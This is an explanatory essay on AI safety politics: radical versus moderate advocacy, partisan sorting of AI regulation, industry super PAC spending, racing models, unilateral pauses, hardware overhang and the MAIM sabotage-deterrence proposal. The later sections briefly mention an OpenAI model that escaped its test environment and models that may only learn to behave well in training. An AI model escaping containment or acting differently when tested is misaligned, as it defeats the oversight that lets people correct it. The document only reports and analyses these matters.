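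The reaction to Amodei's plan fits poorly with Soares's argument. Amodei asked for far more than annual reports, including a power to block training, and Sacks still accused him of regulatory capture. Who makes the proposal may matter more here than how it is worded, because it is easier to accuse the head of an AI company of regulatory capture than a nonprofit that wants to shut the whole industry down.

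Soares's best evidence is the praise for his book from people with no prior connection to MIRI. He says it surprised even the friend who had helped to draft SB 1047, who admitted that the endorsements were "slightly breaking" their model of the Overton window. The friend added that bluntness might work in 2025 even if it would have failed in 2023. Endorsing a book also commits a person to much less than voting for a ban. A retired official can call the subject important without accepting the treaty, and the members of Congress whose support would have hurt them politically kept it private.

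### What moderates learn from their audience

Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research works on precautions that AI companies might adopt even if they are willing to spend little on safety. In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, he defends this work mainly for its effect on his own thinking, not for its political results. The company staff he tries to persuade know the technology well and notice weak arguments. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less and whose attention they must first attract. He thinks this makes it easier for radicals to become careless and repeat slogans.

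Moderates who ask a company to adopt a particular precaution can see whether it does, but radicals who ask for a global ban get little such feedback, and Shlegeris worries that people who merely claim to agree can mislead them. The private praise that Soares reports from members of Congress could mislead in this way. Soares mentions the suspicion that officials say what their listeners want to hear, but he can't disclose the details of most of these conversations, so outsiders can't judge whether the praise is sincere. Shlegeris admits that moderates have had substantial problems of the same kind with supposed allies.

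Yudkowsky objected in the comments that moderation also distorts thinking, because people who want to sound reasonable choose beliefs that sound reasonable. His example was researchers around Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, who in the early 2020s favoured a median forecast of about 2050 for human-level AI and a 5% estimate of the risk. Another commenter replied that a moderate strategy doesn't require moderate beliefs, since someone can think catastrophe likely and still decide that small requests to companies are the most useful thing they personally can do.

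Shlegeris is enthusiastic about many radical projects and does not claim that moderates have the better overall strategy. He attributes part of the difference to specialisation. Radicals and moderates may well need each other's information, since radicals are better placed to learn how much politicians will say in public, and moderates to learn which precautions a company will pay for.

### Lermen's cave

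Unlike Shlegeris, who sees a division of labour between moderates and radicals, Simon Lermen thinks the two conflict. In *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*, he argues that moderates can push a sound position out of the Overton window by creating a new position in the middle. He imagines explorers in a cave where stones have begun to fall. Some want to go deeper for treasure, and others want to leave at once. A third group then proposes continuing with helmets, which makes the people who want to leave look like extremists. When a large rock falls, everyone might have agreed to turn back, but the moderates persuade the reckless to put on helmets instead.

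The story makes the mechanism clear but assumes the answer to the main dispute, because readers can see that the cave is collapsing. If the danger were smaller, or if helmets were the first step towards proper supports for the roof, the moderates would be right. Lermen offers no evidence that a moderate proposal has drawn support away from an AI ban.

American state laws provide some evidence against Lermen's argument, because legislators did not stop at the first half measure. After California required developers to disclose their safety practices, New York passed a frontier safety law in December 2025, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits. But none of these laws limits how capable a model may be, and a country could keep passing stricter reporting rules without getting any closer to a ban.

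The contrast effect and Lermen's effect can be the same change in opinion described from two points of view. Suppose calls for a ban lead Congress to adopt Amodei's proposals. A moderate would call that a success for the radical flank, but Yudkowsky would have helped pass a law he expects to fail. He might also find it harder to persuade legislators who believed they had dealt with the problem.

Amodei's plan may provide the first real test of Lermen's claim because it resembles the helmet, allowing development to continue with precautions and a short wait between steps. If legislators who were ready to vote for the ban switch to the plan and then lose interest in anything stronger, Lermen will have been right. Casar, a sponsor of the original bill, has moved towards a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, but that would still restrict development far more than a waiting period would.

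## How AI safety can become a partisan issue

Casar's narrower ban and Amodei's plan would both need support from Republicans and Democrats, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the United States Senate to overcome a filibuster. A treaty like MIRI's would need 67, more seats than either party has held since the 1960s. Partisan polarization, in which views on an issue split along party lines, would therefore do the most harm to the most drastic demands. One party can still pass a disclosure law in a state it controls, as Democrats did in California.

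### How an issue sorts by party

The process usually has four steps.

1. Politicians from one party adopt a demand, and reporters start to describe it as theirs.
2. Voters who know little about the subject take the cue. Supporters of that party warm to the demand and its opponents cool on it, often without looking at what it contains.
3. Donors, broadcasters and campaign groups reinforce the difference, because attacks on the other side attract money and audiences.
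4. Politicians in the other party who agree with the demand now risk losing a primary, the election in which a party's own voters choose its candidate. They go quiet or lose their seats, and voters become even surer whose issue it is.

The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen demonstrated the second step in *Party over Policy* (2003). He showed American students a generous or a strict welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed even the strict plan if they believed Democrats did, and conservatives backed even the generous one if they believed Republicans did. Most thought they had judged the plan on its merits.

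American opinion on climate change has split along party lines. In 1997, Gallup found that 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the figures were 76% and 42%. The gap had grown from four points to 34, mostly because more Democrats had become convinced. In January 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 78% of Democrats but only 21% of Republicans wanted climate change to be a top priority for the president and Congress. Republicans who disagreed with their party on climate could lose their seats. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, proposed a carbon tax in 2009 and lost his primary heavily the next year, though he had also angered conservatives by voting for the bank bailout.

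Most of this happened before the most drastic climate proposals had much support in Congress, so an issue can become partisan without help from radicals. But a drastic proposal can speed up the split. In December 2018, researchers at Yale and George Mason universities described the Green New Deal, a plan to cut emissions very fast while guaranteeing jobs, to voters without naming its backers. 57% of conservative Republicans supported it. By April 2019, after Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced it in Congress and Fox News had attacked it for weeks, only 32% did. Conservative Republicans had learned whose plan it was, but many had also heard for the first time what it might cost.

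### Whose demand is a ban?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could follow the same course. Both of its sponsors are on the left. Sanders is an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Casar leads the progressive Democrats in the House. The first sponsors of extreme demands probably tend to come from the edges of a party, where politicians with safe seats have the least to lose by backing an idea their colleagues think outlandish.

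Sponsors of a new cause also attach their older causes to it. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes interest groups rushing to use AI to justify whatever they already wanted, which in Sanders's case includes public health insurance and a tax on billionaires. A Republican who fears superintelligence might support a ban on its own, but would find it much harder to support one tied to Sanders's economic programme.

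Trump has already given Republicans a cue by opposing a slowdown in AI development, which he fears would give China an advantage (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Associated Press).

Yet a demand that neither party has claimed can also attract people from both. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". All four had endorsed a 2026 declaration of priorities for AI policy, as had labour unions and a conservative think tank. The priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and "Accountability for AI companies", which are broad enough to appeal to people who don't share the movement's worst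 fears.

Bannon and Sanders also attended the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington that September. *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (Janssen, 2026) describes vigorous applause when Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". But the speeches by members of the House showed how much they disagreed about regulation, and Janssen thought it unclear what action would follow.

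### The moratorium vote

The coalition's biggest success in Congress was blocking a moratorium on state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senator Ted Cruz then wrote a Senate version that tied it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, agreed with him on a five-year compromise, then changed her mind and proposed removing the moratorium. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

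Republican governors and state attorneys general from both parties had opposed the moratorium on state AI laws. Many of them wanted to keep laws that protected children, consumers and artists, a goal that did not depend on believing in superintelligence. The margin of the Senate vote also exaggerates how far senators agreed, because Cruz, who had backed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. Trump continued to oppose state AI laws, and in December 2025 he ordered his administration to challenge them in court.

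A unanimous vote does little to stop an issue from becoming partisan later. In July 1997, US senators voted 95 to 0 against joining a climate treaty that set limits for rich countries but none for developing ones. Gallup found almost no gap between Democrats and Republicans on global warming that year, but within about a decade the parties were far apart.

### What voters in each party think

Most Americans in both parties want stricter rules for AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less. An Associated Press poll of 2,140 adults in late September found that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal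 AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and government-designed tests.

The gap between the parties varies by question. The table includes two questions from *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters in mid-September.

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
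| More anxious than hopeful about AI | Navigator Research | 46% | 34% | 12 |
| Wants more regulation of AI | Navigator Research | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| AI is developing too fast | Ortutay and Sanders | about 75% | about 50% | about 25 |
| Disapproves of Trump's AI policy | *Trump and AI* | 86% | 18% | 68 |

The 13-point partisan gap on AI regulation is already wider than the gap on climate was in 1997, but much narrower than it was in 2008. The comparison is rough because Gallup asked whether global warming had begun, not what the government should do about it.

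*Trump and AI* found that the same Democrats and Republicans who differed by seven points on safety differed by 68 when the question named Trump. Democrats dislike almost everything he does, so their answers are weak evidence of their views on AI. Among Republicans, 77% approved of his overall performance, but only 40% approved of his AI policy and 42% were unsure about it. Asked whether he put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and the rest didn't know. Many Republicans have not followed Trump on AI because they don't know his position. Their support for safety rules could fall once they learn it, much as conservative support for the Green New Deal did.

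Voters have not settled on which party they trust more to handle AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) gave Democrats a lead of 42% to 29% on handling AI, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* also found them well ahead. But *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a New York Times/Siena poll that gave Republicans a small edge. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten people trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better.

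If the parties divide, it may well be over China. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents to a Politico poll saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. They were split on whether the United States should slow down and risk falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. A mild law that restrains only American companies may therefore divide the parties more than a drastic treaty that also binds China. This is roughly consistent with Engagious's focus groups, where most of the conservative men who worried about China supported a binding international agreement.

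### Ideology in seven countries

Left and right also seem to agree in other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants said how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, then chose between pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

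People chose proposals that put safety first about 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Political ideology had no detectable effect on support for regulation or on which proposals people preferred. Instead, people wanted stricter rules if they thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally.

These estimates are good evidence that being on the left or right does not in itself make a person favour AI regulation. They are weaker evidence about American parties, because they pool seven countries and ideology is not the same as party loyalty. Perceived risk also matters, so support could still come to divide along party lines. If Republican politicians persuaded their voters that the warnings were exaggerated, support for regulation among those voters would probably fall, even though their ideology had not affected it before.

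An earlier German survey did find political differences. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed interviews with 1,506 people in June 2023 and found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on what people thought of the European Union's planned AI rules. It classified people by how they intended to vote, which is closer to party loyalty than a left-right scale. Its respondents were also reacting to a real legislative proposal, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's participants judged invented ones that no politician had endorsed.

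### Money on both sides

Donors chose sides on AI regulation before most voters did. In August 2025, a month after the moratorium failed, investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network supports light regulation and a single federal law that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors.

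A rival network, Public First, has heavy backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, calculated that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the midterms by 6 November. Groups that wanted stricter rules outspent their opponents by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. The stricter-rules groups also got much of their money from the AI industry. Gage reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to a nonprofit in the Public First network. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its donations on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PACs.

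The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's frontier safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

After that primary, the industry mostly avoided close contests. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. When Leading the Future did back a Republican in a close Senate race in South Carolina, her opponent nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" and won. Agreeing with the AI industry had become a political liability, at least in some places. Inglis, by contrast, lost his seat after supporting regulation.

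Both networks tried to work with both parties, which should slow partisan sorting. Even so, the election left advocates of stricter rules with allies mainly in the Democratic Party. The Democrats Public First backed won, while most of the Republicans it backed lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska a notable exception. Gage warns that the effect of AI money is hard to separate from the Democrats' general success that year, when they gained more than 40 House seats.

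### Sorting as a campaign strategy

Some groups want AI to become a partisan issue. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together as populists who want to make it politically damaging to take the industry's money and to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Every candidate they targeted in the general election lost, and all but one were Republicans. These groups care more about who controls AI than about extinction. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats running advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races. Democrats had good electoral reasons to run these advertisements whether or not anyone had proposed banning superintelligence.

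Local votes suggest that the anger is not confined to one party. In November, voters in ten states decided 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres against the industry, and Gage counts Trump's populist supporters among those who turned against data centres.

Partisan support may also do less harm than the climate example suggests. *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that when a position is already popular, adopting it makes a politician look better without making the position look worse. When Sanders opposed a brand of surveillance camera, many right-wing commentators insulted him but agreed. Trump has also retreated on unpopular policies, such as tariffs, under intense partisan criticism. On this view, campaigners should welcome anyone with a large audience, because Trump will restrain AI companies only if the issue becomes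 too important to ignore.

The argument is plausible for issues on which people have firm opinions of their own, but the Green New Deal was popular among conservatives only while they knew almost nothing about it. Opinions on AI are probably somewhere in between. Navigator Research found that the share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, still a minority. Support for keeping AI under human control may be firmer than support for a particular bill with Sanders's name on it.

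### Who pays for the warnings

Opponents of regulation often attack how the AI safety cause is funded. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants concerned with existential risk. The most influential include Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, both early investors in Anthropic.

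More recently, safety groups have started paying for popular media. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on them. One YouTube video that ControlAI paid for reached 1.6 million views, while all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had received just over 8,000 combined. The payments helped the group reach people, but they also give opponents evidence for the charge Leicht warned about, that donors had manufactured public concern.

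David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. He also accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, and the company's investors and donations lend some support to that charge. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now campaigns on AI risk, made almost the opposite complaint to The Philadelphia Inquirer, saying that many in the movement may be "too cozy" with AI companies to propose anything that would hurt them much.

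### Would opponents attack any rule?

If the industry's allies would fight every regulation equally hard, extreme measures cannot have caused their opposition, and giving up those measures would not reduce it. Much of the evidence fits this. Leading the Future began a month before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, two months before the statement calling for a superintelligence ban, and a year before the ban bill. The 2023 pause letter may have alarmed its donors, but *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes a narrower aim of blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. One such lawmaker, Bores, had written a safety law for the largest developers, which is much less extreme than a shutdown.

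Sacks has also made the same accusation against very different proposals, and supporting a moderate one did not protect Anthropic from it. He accused the company of regulatory capture in October 2025, a few weeks after California passed SB 53, a disclosure law that Anthropic had supported. In the same dispute, as TechCrunch reported in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, he said that Anthropic had consistently positioned itself as "a foe of the Trump administration". He used the phrase "regulatory capture" again in November 2026 about Amodei's much stronger plan.

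*Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026), an article in Model Republic, describes suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against the AI OVERWATCH Act. The bill would block exports of advanced AI chips to China, a goal that many conservatives might have been expected to share. The similar wording suggests coordination but does not prove that anyone paid for the posts.

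Extreme measures can backfire by making political attacks on AI safety more convincing. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers" for the firebombing at Altman's home. OpenAI would have lobbied on AI laws anyway, but the firebombing gave Lehane an argument that could persuade an undecided senator. The reactions of undecided politicians and voters therefore matter most, since committed opponents would attack the cause regardless.

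There is little sign so far that voters have turned against regulation. Support for it rose between December 2025 and October 2026, a period that included the firebombing and the ban bill, though it might have risen further without them. Politicians may be reacting differently. Merve Hickok, who runs the nonprofit Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that policymakers now either embrace AI safety or, like the Trump administration, push back against it. She attributed this to the large amounts of money going into the opposing camps, not to calls for a ban.

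Republicans who support moderate AI laws would be a better test of backfire than Sacks or Leading the Future. If they stopped supporting bills on testing or incident reports and cited the ban bill, that would be fairly direct evidence. However, they might find it easier to blame Sanders than to admit they had given in to Trump or a donor.

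## How drastic measures can speed up or hide AI development

A ban on superintelligence could raise the risk of catastrophe even if it won votes from both parties, depending on how developers and foreign governments respond. Most reasoning about these responses relies on mathematical models and historical analogies, because no government has yet banned the development of more capable AI.

### A race in which precautions cost time

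Racing means cutting safety effort or raising speed to avoid falling behind a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a simple game in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

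How much safety the teams choose depends on three other quantities:

- n is the number of teams.
- e is enmity, or how much the teams dislike losing to one another. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.
- µ is the importance of capability. Each team's c is a random number between 0 and µ. If µ is large, the teams usually differ so much that skipping precautions rarely changes who wins. If µ is small, recklessness can decide the race.

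Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Beating an equally careful rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is ε × s × e/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε, an expected loss of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

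s = µ/(e × n),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1.

With two teams, maximum enmity and µ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's capability. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
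|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them raise the risk in every column, and, surprisingly, so does more knowledge of the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay ahead. More teams can lower the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field is more likely to produce a very capable winner that had no need to take risks.

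Armstrong and colleagues did not write about activism, but drastic measures would plausibly change the quantities in their game as follows.

| Measure | Likely change |
|---|---|
| A treaty that closes or merges projects | n falls, and e may fall if the parties come to trust each other |
| A pause in one country | n falls, but the most careful teams may be the ones that leave |
| A date after which a ban applies | µ falls in effect, because skipping tests does more to help a team finish in time |
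| Sabotage, or threats of it | e rises |
| Pressure that drives work into secrecy | Teams know less about each other, with mixed results |
| Warnings that convince the racers themselves | e falls if they fear extinction, but rises if they mainly fear a rival's dominance |

The entry on warnings follows from the game's definition of enmity, e, which measures how bad a team thinks a rival's success would be compared with a disaster. If a team comes to believe that a disaster would kill everyone, losing to a rival should seem less bad relative to that.

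The teams in this game are all equally cautious by nature, cannot hide or drop out, and face no regulator. The game can therefore suggest the direction of an effect, but not its size.

### When only one side stops

Suppose the leading company is 90 days ahead of its nearest rival, and the rival keeps up its pace whatever the leader does. If the leader pauses for 60 days, it is still 30 days ahead. If it pauses for 180 days, the rival ends up 90 days ahead.

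The result depends heavily on the rival's pace during the pause. A rival that relied on copying the leader might slow to half its normal speed, and would then need 180 days to catch up. If it instead used the pause to attract money and staff, and worked at one and a half times its normal speed, it would catch up in 60 days.

The leader also gains no extra delay by pausing for longer than its lead. If it would reach some dangerous capability 90 days before its rival, a 60-day pause delays the first arrival by 60 days, but a 180-day pause delays it by only 90 because the rival gets there first.

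MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* accepts this reasoning. It estimates that a pause by the United States alone might provide about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China without global enforcement might provide a couple of years before someone else did. It concludes that a halt has to cover every country. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is much less ambitious, but it would still use up at least two-thirds of a 90-day lead over a foreign rival.

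How bad it is to lose the lead depends on what one thinks a careful developer could achieve. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, it hardly matters who builds it first. Someone who thinks a careful company has a fair chance of success would see a long unilateral pause as a serious mistake.

*Pause For Thought*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a compromise called a surgical pause. The leader keeps working until just before AI becomes dangerous, then pauses for nearly the length of its lead to do safety research. If China were two years behind, the ideal pause would last 1.9999 years. A single company could do this without a law or a treaty. But it would have to know how close its AI was to becoming dangerous and how far behind its rivals were. With a lead of 90 days, an error of a few weeks could make it lose the race.

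### The rush before a deadline

MIRI's draft would ban new training above a certain scale but let people keep using existing models. That is easier to accept than a rule that takes products away from customers, but it gives a developer that expects the ban a strong reason to finish its largest training run first.

People have responded to other laws in this way. The economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael studied forest owners in North Carolina, where American law restricts logging around the nests of an endangered woodpecker. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), they found that owners with land closer to known woodpeckers were more likely to fell their trees, and to fell them younger. Some owners apparently destroyed the habitat before the birds could arrive and trigger the restrictions.

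AI companies have less room to speed up than those forest owners had, because they are already competing hard to release models early. But they could still cut the time they spend on safety tests. There is no well-documented case of a developer doing this because of a proposed ban, but no legislature has given developers a firm date to beat. The 2023 pause letter set no such date, and the leading companies went on developing stronger models without the six-month break it requested.

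Lawmakers can weaken the incentive to rush training before a limit takes effect by applying the limit to every model trained after they announce the bill. They sometimes do this with changes in tax law. A treaty is harder to backdate, since negotiations can last years and everyone can follow them.

### Work that moves out of sight

A ban may also change who develops AI and where. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, predicted in *AI pause will likely backfire* that illegal laboratories would appear in countries that paused and would train their models remotely on computers abroad. She also predicted that the researchers who cared least about safety would join companies in countries without a pause, perhaps without moving there. In both cases, less careful people would do the most dangerous work, and regulators could not easily inspect it.

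States can hide much more than companies. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. The convention had no inspection system, so the case shows what can happen under an unverified ban but is weaker evidence against a ban with inspections.

Attacks can also drive a programme into hiding. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to build a bomb but had no firm weapons programme, and that the attack led Saddam Hussein to start one in secret. The bombing gained time by forcing Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method, but Iraq then pursued the weapon with more determination.

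AI companies could not hide as completely as Iraq did, because the largest data centres use enormous amounts of power and give off heat. But an activist who damaged one would give its owner a reason to build the next one somewhere less conspicuous and to admit fewer visitors, some of whom might be outside safety testers.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

If a ban stops companies from training larger models but not from buying or improving chips, they can use all the accumulated computing power as soon as the ban ends. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. AI might then improve suddenly, leaving people less time to notice and correct problems.

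Belrose used the price of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, to calculate how large the jump could be. Between 2006 and 2021, the performance available at a given price doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much performance after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after a 20-year pause. A six-month pause would add only about 15%, so this danger mostly concerns long pauses. The calculation leaves out any extra chips companies might buy during the pause.

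According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, the danger also depends on what happens after a pause ends. Developers might catch up with where they would have been, or resume their old rate of progress from a lower starting point. Governments might lift the limits gradually or all at once. Even in the worst case, AI after a pause would be no more advanced than it would have been without one. The pause would have delayed dangerous systems but made the final stage of their development faster.

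Such jumps seem to have been rare in other technologies. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a post on LessWrong, answers "No". In the comments, readers proposed the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size and number of warships, as a counterexample. One reader estimated that American aircraft carrier strength grew about eightfold during the Second World War, after the treaty lapsed in 1936. Another replied that the United States was fighting Japan and would have built many ships anyway. The poster checked figures for naval tonnage, found some wrong by a factor of ten, and still thought overhang was uncommon.

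The precedents are only moderately reassuring, because governments have rarely halted a valuable technology while its main ingredient kept getting cheaper. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped the major powers from building new fleets of battleships for a time, but it is a clearer precedent for evasion. Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported the weight of its ships and Japan eventually left.

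### Belrose's case against a pause

Belrose, who wrote the essay for a 2023 debate, thought critics and supporters of a pause often had different policies in mind. Supporters imagined an ideal version that covered the whole world, included chips and ended gradually. Belrose judged the idea by the version governments would probably adopt if campaigners succeeded, which would cover a few Western countries, leave out chips and end in a political quarrel.

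The essay's main scientific objection is that a pause would deprive safety researchers of the models they need to study. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing like a general AI to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, and Belrose thinks much of it was useless or misleading. A pause would limit them to testing their ideas on GPT-4 or weaker models, which Belrose considered already well under control.

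Belrose was also optimistic about controlling stronger models. Developers can examine and change every number in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with the connections in a human brain. Training adjusts those numbers to improve the model's score, and a secret plan to harm people would not improve it, so Belrose expected training to remove such a plan. One commenter answered that current tools could not reliably distinguish a model that would behave well anywhere from one that had only learned to behave well in training.

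*Pause For Thought* recounts that Daniel Filan, another participant, defended the early theorists and said Bostrom had described something like the direction later research took. Belrose's objection is also weaker now, because a pause in late 2026 would leave researchers with far more capable models to study than GPT-4, which they would have had in a 2023 pause. Some of these newer models misbehave in ways that GPT-4 could not, such as the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment.

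The same post reports a disagreement about treaties. Belrose thought most of them fail and that one strict enough to succeed would require something close to global tyranny. David Manheim, who supported a regulatory pause, replied that most treaties do some good without meeting all their aims, and that none had led to tyranny. He cited the bans on human cloning and ozone-destroying chemicals. *Pause For Thought* also considers a world dictatorship unlikely, because an AI treaty would be more likely to go unsigned or fail.

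That is a good answer to the fear of tyranny, but it partly supports Belrose's first point. If a global treaty is likely to fail, campaigners who ask for one may get a partial pause instead. Some supporters see a partial pause as a stop-gap that gives governments time to negotiate. In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, Belrose replied that calling it a stop-gap does not ensure a global agreement, and asked whether a partial pause would be worse than no pause if no agreement followed. In the example of the 90-day lead, a pause that lasts until there is a treaty is useful if the treaty takes two months but harmful if it takes two years, at least for anyone who cares which company wins.

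Manheim concluded from the debate that most participants disagreed about predictions rather than values. People who expected AI to be controllable opposed a pause, and those who did not supported it. If he is right, better evidence about how models behave could change minds on both sides.

### States that threaten sabotage

Governments could also try to stop each other's AI projects by force, without waiting for an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded.

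The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which each side refrains from attacking because the other could strike back. Under MAIM, however, a rival attacks first to prevent a danger. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes sabotage escalating from cyberattacks and the secret corruption of models to the destruction of data centres or chip factories. If the threat is credible enough, states may restrain themselves without anyone having to carry it out.

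In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call for states to deter "intelligence recursion", their term for AI research carried out entirely by AI. They argue that such work would be hard to hide because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, most AI companies have poor security, and spies would be watching rivals' projects anyway.

Critics doubt that the spies would see enough. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, considers both false alarms and missed threats. American officials might see China collecting advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake it for a superintelligence project and order an attack. Or they might count chips carefully but miss a new algorithm. Arnold notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with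 a model that needed much less computing power than they expected.

MAIM also gives any state that fears sabotage good reason to understate its progress and guard its laboratories, which makes its rival's estimates less accurate. Spying can even speed up the race, because an agent sent to assess a rival's progress may bring back the rival's methods. Arnold is most concerned about a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack and decides to attack first.

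Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They want states to reduce the dangers by agreeing on warnings, inspections and a clear order of escalation. The reply is fair but incomplete, because a doctrine that makes sabotage more acceptable could still make it more common. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing from them.

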